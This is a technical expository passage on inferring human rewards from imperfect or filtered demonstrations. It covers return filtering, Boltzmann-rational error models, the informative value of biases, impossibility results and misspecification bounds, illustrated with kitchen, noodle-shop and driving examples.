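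The fix is to train a second policy on all the data without outcome labels and use it to cancel the averaging:

new policy ∝ (policy for the outcome ÷ policy without labels) × original policy for that goal

On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the median improvement was only 3%. It was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals, so the standard tasks may have hidden the problem by being unusually balanced. (Their proof of convergence also requires discarding attempts by policies too unlike the one for the goal in question, but they left that step out of these experiments.)

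The ratio in brackets is also useful for reward inference because it is proportional to the probability that each action leads to the labelled outcome. If the label means "passed the filter", the ratio gives the relative pass rate of each action, which is required for the corrected likelihood. Someone who has kept even a small unfiltered sample could therefore estimate these rates.

### Easy starting positions

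Returns also depend on where an attempt begins. In the kitchen, each step has a reward of -1 and putting a mug in the rack has a reward of 20, so a successful run reaches a return of 10 if it takes at most ten steps. A person who starts two steps away can waste eight steps and still pass the filter. From ten steps away, only a perfect run passes, and no run from further away does. The kept runs would show people dawdling near the dishwasher and never far from it, so being near the dishwasher could look rewarding in itself.

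Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, address this by comparing each attempt with the best return among attempts that started nearby. An attempt's weight falls as it drops further below that best return:

weight = exp(−(return − best nearby return)² ÷ 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. They tested this on simulated reaching and driving tasks, using demonstrations generated by computer policies. It did much better than weighting by raw return, which performed about as well as ignoring returns. A policy trained with raw returns sees too few attempts from the difficult starting positions and then fails there.

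However, this remedy can make the selection of lucky runs worse. In the safe-or-risky example, the best nearby return is a win of 10. A safe run falls 9 short and a losing gamble falls 10 short, so the formula penalizes them almost equally. Comparing attempts with a nearby average instead of a maximum would reduce this problem, but some good attempts from difficult starts would then get no more credit than ordinary ones. Cao and Sadigh also note that two nearby positions may have an obstacle between them, which makes them not comparable.

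### Bad states that disappear

A filter can remove every example of a bad state, along with the evidence of how often it occurs. Suppose people take the direct route even though the cat makes one run in 20 end in a broken mug. Because they accept this risk, there is a limit to how much they can dislike broken mugs. If a filter removes the runs with breakages, a learner that estimates risks from the remaining runs will estimate no risk on the direct route. People's choice of that route then puts no upper limit on the penalty for a broken mug, so a penalty of 2,000 fits the remaining runs about as well as the true penalty of 20. With any penalty above 60, the robot would switch to the detour if it later learned about the cat.

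*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives evidence that learned models underestimate dangers missing from their data. A driving world model generates video of what might happen next on the road. Most driving datasets contain almost no collisions, partly because crashes are rare and partly because the drivers recording the data usually avoid them. When given footage from just before real accidents, two existing models often generated video without the collision. A model trained on a roughly even mix of ordinary driving and accident data predicted the collisions more faithfully.

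The added accidents may not explain all of this difference. The new model's training also put extra weight on the parts of the picture containing other road users, and its test scenes came from the same accident dataset as some of its training videos. But its rate of false collisions in routine driving stayed low, so it had not simply learned to predict a crash everywhere.

The paper then uses the model to choose between possible routes, scoring each predicted future with a reward function that penalises collisions. The penalty has no effect if the model never predicts a collision. A robot trained on filtered data can therefore act badly even when it is given the right reward function.

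### When a filter is harmless

Filtering is safest in deterministic tasks, where the same actions from the same start always produce the same result. Each trajectory has a fixed return, so it either always passes the filter or always fails. Under the trajectory version of the Boltzmann model, filtering does not change the relative odds of any two kept trajectories, so a learner can compare them without correction.

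The learner still has to treat the dropped trajectories as possible. In the kitchen example, a filter at 10 keeps the eight-step direct runs and removes the twelve-step detours. A learner that assumes nobody took the detour will rank the routes correctly but put no limit on how much worse the detour is, when the true difference is 4. Conditioning on the filter avoids this error, but the learner still can't infer the size of the difference from the kept runs.

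Models of single actions need more care even here, because a person's later mistakes affect the outcome as chance would. Suppose one route is as short as another but easier to get wrong. The filter will remove a larger share of the attempts that took it, so people will seem to have chosen the first step along that route less often than they did.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive conditions under which selecting for high returns produces a near-optimal policy. For methods like the Decision Transformer, with unlimited data and a well-chosen target return, they show that the loss compared with the best policy is at most

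ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

Here ε is the chance that an action has an unusual result, α is the smallest share of attempts from any starting state that achieve the target return, and H is the number of steps. The loss is zero if ε is zero and every starting state has some attempts that reach its best return. With ten steps, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 13, which exceeds the maximum possible return of 10, so the guarantee is useless. This limit is for the worst case, and the loss will be smaller in many real tasks.

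Brandfonbrener and colleagues obtain similar results for copying only the top fraction of attempts, the method closest to an ordinary return filter. This method has the added weakness of learning nothing from the attempts it drops. Even in a deterministic task, good attempts may be so rare that the learner needs an enormous dataset to find any. In one such task they construct, the number of attempts required grows like 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task requires around ten billion attempts.

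The amount of data can also determine whether a filter helps, even in much simpler tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues trained policies to move left or right along a line, using either every attempt or only those that reached the far ends. Filtering gave worse results with little data and better results with plenty, because the kept attempts were more successful but fewer.

There may be no single safe threshold even for a fixed dataset. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), an audit of filters based on how smoothly a robot moves, warns that a filter that helps one cloned policy can harm another that differs in type or in how it represents actions.

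## Can imperfect behaviour say more about the reward than perfect behaviour?

A return filter doesn't separate bad choices from bad luck. Even a filter that did, and removed only mistakes, would discard information about the reward. The simplest case is a choice between two buttons, where the left one is worth more and luck plays no part.

When a person chooses repeatedly between two buttons and never errs, they press the better one every time, whether it is worth slightly more or a thousand times more. An observer therefore learns which button is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person errs more often when the buttons are closer in value, so an observer can estimate the gap from the error rate. If such a person has β = 1 and presses the better button 88 times in 100, the estimated gap is ln(88/12) ≈ 2.0, with a standard error of about 0.3.

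Deleting the 12 mistakes leaves 88 presses of the left button and none of the right. If the gap were 2, the probability of 88 left presses in a row would be about 1 in 70,000. With a gap of 5 it would be 55%, and with a gap of 10 it would be 99.6%. A larger gap always fits the data better, so the estimate goes to infinity. A prior that favours moderate rewards would keep the estimate finite, but the estimate would then mostly reflect the prior.

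The figure of 2.0 depends on knowing β, since a gap of 4 with β = 0.5 would also produce 88 presses in 100. With three buttons, mistakes are useful even when β is unknown. If someone presses A 80 times, B 15 times and C 5 times, the gap between A and C is about 1.7 times the gap between A and B, whatever β is.

### How often should a person be wrong?

Someone who presses at random reveals nothing, so the most informative error rate must lie somewhere between never and half the time. If p is the probability of pressing left and the observer knows β, the information that each press gives about the gap (the Fisher information, which determines how small the standard error can be) is

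β² × p × (1 − p)

For a fixed gap, the information per press is highest when β times the gap is about 2.4, which means about one mistake in every 12 presses. The person in the example errs at close to that rate. Someone who errs once in 150 presses gives 38% of the maximum information per press, and someone who errs 38 times in 100 gives about 13%.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, run into the same difficulty with near-perfect behaviour. Their observer watches an algorithm learn which of several slot machines pays best, and tries to infer the algorithm's current estimates of the machines' payouts. As the algorithm settles on one machine, small errors in the observer's estimate of its choice probabilities produce large errors in the inferred gaps. In the two-button example, mistaking a probability of 88% for 89% shifts the inferred gap by 0.1, but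 mistaking 98% for 99% shifts it by 0.7. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* therefore measures success only on rounds where the algorithm still had a fair chance of choosing either machine.

If mistakes are useful, a learner might benefit from seeking out people who make them. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 21 simulated teachers who compared pairs of restaurants and whose β ranged from 0 to 4. For each question, choosing the teacher expected to be most informative worked better than always asking the most reliable one. Reliable teachers were more useful early on, when the learner didn't know which features people liked. Less reliable teachers were more useful later, when it needed to learn how much people liked each one. The learner knew every teacher's β in advance, which is a generous assumption.

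### Order and size in longer tasks

Skalse and colleagues prove that the difference between perfect and noisy choosers also holds in tasks with many steps. An optimal policy is compatible with any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal. A Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β rules out most of those changes. The two kinds that remain possible are potential shaping and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

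They find a similar contrast when people compare whole trajectories. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, whereas Boltzmann-noisy comparisons also reveal the differences between them. Those differences matter when outcomes depend on chance. In the kitchen, the direct route has a higher average return than the detour, despite the risk from the cat. If a breakage gave a return of −128 instead of −28, the three outcomes would keep the same order, but the direct route would average only 5 and the robot should take the detour.

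The proofs assume unlimited data and exactly Boltzmann noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances. Skalse and Abate state the result for policies at any β, so with unlimited data, a person who almost never errs determines the reward as precisely as one who errs often, although the observer must wait much longer to see the mistakes.

### Eight biases in simulation

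Real people also make systematic errors, and it is less obvious that these should help in inferring the reward. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people because nobody can recruit a volunteer who has exactly one bias. Also, to check an inferred reward, researchers would first have to find out the volunteer's true reward, which requires the same assumptions about bias that they want to test.

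A simulated person consists of a known reward and a planner, a procedure that turns the reward into a policy. A rational planner repeats the Bellman update until the values stop changing:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × (r + γV(s′))

where V(s) is the value of a state and P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Each of the eight irrational planners alters one part of this. Optimism and the illusion of control distort P. The prospect-theory bias distorts r, combining loss aversion with less sensitivity to larger amounts. Two forms of short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting change the weight on future reward. The remaining two planners replace the maximum with a softer average, which gives Boltzmann noise, or replace the sum of present and future reward with the larger of the two, which gives someone who cares mainly about the best moment.

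The learner watched a trajectory and applied Bayes' rule to every candidate reward:

P(reward | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | reward) × P(reward)

Because the calculation was exact, any failure had to come from the behaviour and not from a weak algorithm. The learner was also given the person's bias and its strength. The measure of error was log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the true reward.

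Log loss connects to mutual information, which measures how much behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward | behaviour)

H is entropy. Four equally likely rewards have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. If the behaviour always narrows them down to two equally likely ones, the remaining entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and the mutual information is the reduction, which is also ln 2. A learner with the right model of the person has an average log loss equal to the remaining entropy, and no inference method can do better on average.

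Chan and colleagues started with 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Many bias settings, particularly the extreme ones, made inference worse than it was with a rational person. But every bias except the prospect-theory one had at least one setting that made inference better, and the advantage grew with longer trajectories. After 30 steps, strong optimism gave the best inference.

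The runner-up was the illusion of control with n = 0.1. This setting is the opposite of an illusion of control, because the person treats an action that works 80% of the time as though it worked only 53% of the time. The comparison also uses the best setting of each bias, chosen after the fact, so it shows that some biases can be informative but not that a typical biased person is.

The second test was a five-by-five grid with slippery ice, a hole and two rewards worth between 0 and 4 each. The results were similar, and here we can see why. When the far reward is worth 4, a rational person detours round the hole to reach it, whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth anything at all, so we can tell from their behaviour which of the two values it has. Optimism helped next to the hole, where a rational person moves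 away whatever the rewards are, while an optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger one.

### The driver who leaves the road

In the third test, a simulated driver tried to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The four possible rewards differed in the weight they gave to keeping to a target speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 time steps ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
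|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A learner that guessed evenly among the four rewards would have a log loss of 1.386. At horizon 7 the learner did almost that, because the driver merged similarly under all four. At horizons 3 and 5, a driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged. A learner that narrowed the four rewards to two would have a loss of about 0.690.

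A return filter would presumably drop the off-road trajectories first, and they are the ones that identify the drivers in a hurry.

Chan and colleagues also tried an algorithm that returns a single best-fitting set of reward weights. The similarity between the inferred and true weights, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, was 0.999 when the demonstrator planned 3 steps ahead and 0.350 when it planned 7. These figures overstate the algorithm's accuracy, because its search began at the true weights to avoid getting stuck elsewhere. The most accurate reward didn't produce the best driving. On a scale where 1 is optimal, a car that followed the inferred reward scored 0.939 when the demonstrator planned 3 steps ahead, 0.981 for 5 steps and 0.856 for 7.

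### How large can the advantage be?

Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, rational behaviour has zero mutual information with the reward while some irrational behaviour identifies the reward completely. Their proof uses a task where one action always gives a positive reward and every other action gives none. A rational person takes the rewarded action whatever the amount, so an observer learns nothing about the amount. A person could instead follow a code, with a different pattern of actions for each possible amount, and an observer who knew the code could work out the amount. With two actions and ten states there are 2¹⁰ patterns, enough to label 1,024 different rewards. This person is sending a message and barely pursuing the reward, and Chan and colleagues accept that the example is contrived.

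The other proposition replaces the code with ordinary Boltzmann noise. There is one state and two actions, worth θ and 0, where θ is a positive whole number. A rational person always takes the better action. A Boltzmann-rational one takes it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βθ))

which is different for every θ, so the policy identifies θ exactly. This is the two-button example again, for any number of possible gaps.

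The proposition is about the policy, but a learner only sees samples from it. With β = 1, the error rate is 27% if θ is 1 and 12% if θ is 2, and a hundred choices would usually be enough to tell these apart. If θ is 10 or 11, the person errs about once in 22,000 or 60,000 choices respectively, which is too rare for any realistic set of demonstrations to distinguish the two values.

### Mistakes that carry no information

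Imperfect behaviour helped in all these cases because it changed with the reward, but plenty of bad behaviour doesn't. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. A person facing several slot machines tries them at random for a fixed number of rounds, then sticks with whichever paid best. The random stage is full of poor choices, but they would have been the same whatever the machines paid. An observer who sees only the choices learns which machine paid best, but nothing about how much less the others paid.

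Guo and colleagues also show how much bad behaviour an observer needs when it does depend on the reward. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1 and the person tries an inferior machine n times on average. Then no method can guarantee an average error in that machine's estimated payout below

1 ÷ (16√n)

Halving this limit takes four times as many tries. The paper gives estimators that reach the limit, up to constant factors, for two standard ways of learning which machine is best. In both, the person gives up on a machine sooner if it is much worse than the rest, so the timing of the last few tries shows how bad the machine was.

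*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if an observer assumes only that a person eventually learns, meaning that their average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can be sure of learning the best action but nothing else. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and their estimates converge on the truth, the observer can also recover the reward values, up to a constant, by counting how often the person chooses each action.

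Someone who is still learning can even reveal preferences that an expert can't. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows the odds has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A beginner who likes apples and happens to get one will tend to repeat the action, so an observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from the beginner's next choice.

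They then tried four reward functions related by potential shaping, which an observer of a fixed Boltzmann policy cannot tell apart. For a simulated learner with β = 5, the probability the observer assigned to the true reward approached 1 over 500 attempts. Shaping doesn't change the final policy, but it changes the rewards received along the way and therefore how the person learns. On a small grid, however, learners were more informative than practised people when β was 2 but less informative when it was 10.

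### What happens when the learner has the wrong model

All of these gains require the learner to know how the person errs. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with the same biased people, but this time the learner treated them all as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The harm to the inference was far larger than the differences between biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

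Evidence can leave a learner worse off than no evidence if the learner misinterprets it. In the grid, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the near reward because the far one is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both rewards, and concludes that the near one can't be much smaller than the far one. More demonstrations of the same kind make it more confident in this conclusion, even if it is wrong. With two candidate reward functions, a learner that gives each a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69, but one that gives the true function a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6.

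The learner often needed only a roughly correct model of the person's bias. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others discounted the future too steeply. Even a learner that mistook one of these forms of short-sightedness for the other did better than the Boltzmann learner.

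Giles and Chan found the same pattern with people who were still learning. Their observer began with a 4% probability on each of 25 rewards. When it wrongly assumed that a learner was already practised, its probability for the true reward had barely risen after 181 attempts. It usually did much better when it allowed for learning, even with the wrong value for one parameter of the learning rule. For a person whose true value was 0.5, any assumed value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

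Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about the Boltzmann model in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They chose several rewards, asked each person to work towards them, and used the results to estimate that person's β. The model inferred rewards better with a fitted β than with the usual default of 1, even when the simulated people had systematic biases. Fitting β also helped in a study with real people.

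Most of the harm came from setting β too high. Suppose a person picks an action worth 2 less than the best one. With β = 1, that choice is 0.14 times as likely as the best action under the true reward. With β = 10, it is about two billionths as likely, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward after a single mistake. If β is too low, the learner only stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β is unknown.

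This may explain part of the damage that Chan and colleagues saw, since they kept β at 10 whatever the person did. The two studies also measured different things. Ghosal and colleagues mainly measured how much reward a robot loses by acting on the reward function it inferred, and a robot can infer the wrong reward function and still choose good actions. Their calibration step is hard to copy outside a laboratory because people must pursue a reward that the researchers already know.

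*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It proposes a lower β for individual judgements that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. This limits how much a biased judgement can mislead the learner, but it doesn't extract the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in biased behaviour.

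To use that information, a learner needs a reasonably accurate account of real people's errors. Chan and colleagues had one because they wrote the errors themselves, for simulated people in small worlds. They suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate in a deliberately short-sighted way, which would at least make the type of error known. Learning the errors from data is harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) found that the benefit of learning them was much smaller than the loss from the approximate planner this required. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that no amount of observed behaviour can determine the reward of someone whose rationality is unknown.

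## What if the learner is wrong about why the person failed?

Someone who walks past an open noodle shop and eats lunch at a café further on may dislike noodles, or may love them and have failed to get them, perhaps because they thought the shop was closed. The walk looks the same either way, so what a learner concludes about the person's tastes depends on what it assumes about their beliefs.

Let the café be worth 0. Noodles are worth 3 to someone who likes them and −1 to someone who doesn't. Anyone who thinks the shop is closed expects only a wasted trip to the door, which also has a value of −1. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they walk past with these probabilities:

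| | Knows the shop is open | Thinks it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles | 5% | 73% |
| Dislikes noodles | 73% | 73% |

Suppose a learner starts with even odds and assumes that everyone knows the opening hours. After one walk, it puts the odds that the person dislikes noodles at 15 to 1, and after five walks at about 870,000 to 1. After one walk, a learner that starts with equal probabilities for all four cells still puts the chance that the person likes noodles at 35%, and this never drops below a third however often they walk past. The person would behave the same way in three of the cells, so more walks can't separate them. Telling the person that the shop is open would help, because someone who likes noodles would then usually go in.

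### A reward and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result generalises this problem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, p(R), but observes it perfectly, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

For any planner p, they define an anti-planner, −p, that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative:

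−p(R) = p(−R)

If we give the anti-planner the negated reward, the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R). Someone who likes noodles and plans sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who hates noodles and plans as badly as the first person plans well. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because both pairs of planner and reward produce the same behavior in all of them.

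Other pairs of planner and reward function also fit the behaviour. The reward could be zero everywhere, with a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward is. Or the reward could be 1 for doing exactly what the person did and 0 for anything else, which would mean that someone who broke a mug wanted to break it. Every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with some planner. So whatever policy a robot adopts to help the person, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return.

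Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange pairs above add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. A sensible pair has to include extra facts about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Its negated version is only two minus signs longer. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't favor the sensible pair.

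Parts of this argument are unproven. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They conjecture that sensible pairs are complex, citing evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and even change their own minds about it. Small differences in length could also matter more than "comparable complexity" suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if negation took ten bits, the sensible pair would start out about 1,000 times as likely as its opposite. But a planner that minimises needn't be longer than one that maximises, and this advantage wouldn't make the sensible pair more likely relative to the strange pairs.

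One reply is that people infer each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. Ordinary IRL already makes one by assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a positive β, and so chooses better actions more often. This rules out the anti-planner. So the result shows that reward inference needs assumptions about the person, not that it's hopeless.

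Another reply is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She might want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing, and guess from his confidence that his hand is even better. These two goals are opposites in this hand. A learner could tell them apart if it could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but it would first have to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to.

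Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) respond by restricting the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That alone still allows the anti-planner, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

Assuming competence is easiest to justify when people succeed. A learner that uses failures relies on the same assumption where it is least secure.

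### How wrong can the model be?

Any realistic model of a person will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study a learner with unlimited data and a wrong model of the person. The learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if its model were right. They ask whether this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

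For a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, the answer is yes if, and in general only if, the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state. The proof also requires the person to take every action occasionally. The person can otherwise be irrational in any way. But the noodle lover who thinks the shop is closed walks past 73% of the time, which violates the first condition. So does the behaviour in the kitchen example, where most people took the detour.

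A learner can get the optimal policies right but the sizes of the rewards wrong. Suppose the better option in one decision is worth 10 more and the person picks it 60% of the time, while in another it is worth only 1 more and they pick it 90% of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the better options are worth about 0.4 and 2.2 more, respectively. A robot using these numbers makes both decisions correctly, but if it can get only one right, it prioritizes the less important one. The correct ranking of all policies is guaranteed only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner's β can be wrong.

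A learner that assumes people act optimally does worse. Skalse and Abate prove that this model is not robust to any misspecification, even if the learner only needs to recover the optimal policies.

These are strict tests, since a slightly wrong reward function might be good enough. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure how far the inferred reward is from the true one. Their distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. To compute the distance, they first remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping. They then rescale what remains to the same size and halve the distance between the results.

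Skalse and Abate show that even with this more forgiving measure, if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour, a slight error in the observed policy can lead to almost the largest possible error in the inferred reward. Both the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are continuous. With two buttons and β = 1, a person presses the left one 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than the right, and 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This is harmless if the person is nearly indifferent, but someone with strong preferences who chooses very carelessly would behave the same way.

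Getting the discount factor γ wrong causes a different problem. Suppose a robot can go to the dishwasher directly or by way of the sink, and we add 950 to the reward for reaching the sink and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. If the person's γ is 0.95, the later loss is discounted to 950, so the two changes cancel and the person's behaviour stays the same. For a planner with γ = 0.94, the loss is discounted to 940, so the changes make the sink route look better by 10. Larger changes to the reward can make this distortion as large as we like. Skalse and Abate prove that any mismatch in γ rules out a guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one.

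The same is true when the learner is wrong about where actions lead. In one of their examples, a person on a slippery grid who tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each result, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person's behaviour can't show which is correct. A learner that thinks the floor isn't slippery expects to move straight right every time, so it would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

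These theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of confusable reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Limiting the possible rewards can help. In the sink example, if nothing could shift a reward by more than 20, the mismatch in γ would change the comparison by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions to avoid their negative results, but warn that the allowed rewards must still include the true one.

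### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results. In its setting, a list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The paper measures errors in the model of the person by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

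For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, and for any dataset and model of the person, Hong and colleagues can construct a demonstrator who is as close to the model as we like in every state. The demonstrator's most likely actions are the recorded ones, but the learner's squared error in θ is still more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the change hardly affects the overall divergence, but all the learner's data come from inside them. A real person is very unlikely to have a bias that matches the dataset in this way.

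The good news requires an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. A constant c > 0 measures how strongly the condition holds. Then, on average over datasets,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the person

The average is over the states the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error, so better models of people should help. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, so it isn't safe to assume the condition holds.

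They also derive limits on the divergence for two common biases. If the person has false beliefs about where actions lead, it is at most

2 × A × M × Δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where A is the number of actions, M is the largest possible size of a reward and Δ is the largest total error in the person's probabilities for any action. If the person instead has the wrong discount factor, γ′, the limit is

2 × A × M × |γ − γ′| ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

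Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they are loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.9, a Δ of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 8, while a model that gave every action equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.4.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In small grids with simulated biases, and in the computer game Lunar Lander, small errors in the learner's model of the person produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumes expert piloting could easily conclude that they were aiming closer. As the researchers moved the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot towards a policy trained to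 imitate the players, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two lists of numbers is a poor measure of how much two reward functions differ. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the best behaviour, while two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are close together but reward opposite behaviour. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

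A difference in what the learner has to infer helps reconcile the two sets of results. The position of a landing pad is a single number with an obvious meaning, which potential shaping can't obscure. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including ones that add 950 at the sink and subtract 1,000 immediately afterwards. Learning from failures should therefore be safer when the learner already knows roughly what people might want and has only a few details to fill in. Even then, a badly wrong model of the person can do serious damage, as Chan and colleagues found with only four candidate rewards in their driving task.

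### Modelling the mistake

The most direct fix is to include the person's likely mistakes in the learner's model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer a person's preferences together with their beliefs and their tendency to give in to temptation. The simulated person walks around a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, and may be wrong about which are open.

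A person may also discount hyperbolically, for example by dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. With this rule, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee this change of mind, from sophisticated people, who do. A naive person heading for the café passes a donut store and goes in, while a sophisticated person with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the store.

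The learner assigns a probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. In one test, it was given data on someone who chose donuts twice and the café once, taking the long way round on the café trip. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A learner without a model of temptation inferred that they preferred donuts and attributed the detour to random error.

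Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the split could easily be even. There is better evidence that people use such explanations. When 120 people rated possible reasons for the donut stop and the long detour, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the stop and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the inferred preference is correct, because the judges could share the same mistaken assumptions.

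This approach needs several observations of the same person in situations where the possible explanations predict different behavior, and information about what the person could have known. Someone also has to list the possible mistakes in advance. If the true cause isn't on the list, the learner will attribute the failure to one that is. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after some late nights. The student underestimated how long writing takes. A learner that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

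### Learning the mistake from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the list by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When the rewards in some tasks are known, the method has two steps:

1. Adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the network, and in each new task adjust the reward until the network reproduces what the person did there.

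When no rewards are known, Shah and colleagues keep the planner close to an optimal one while fitting the planner and the rewards together. Both versions need behaviour from many similar tasks, and the first also needs the true rewards for some of them. The network planned too poorly for the method to help overall, so they concluded that for the foreseeable future a learner would need some built-in knowledge of human bias as well as data.

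Supervised Reward Inference, the method Schwarzer and colleagues used to learn from gestures, drops the planner. It needs a dataset of tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network condenses the behaviour into a short numerical summary. A second takes this summary and any state, and predicts the state's reward. Training makes the predictions as close as possible to the labels. The labelled states don't have to appear in the recordings, so designers can choose states the robot is likely to visit later.

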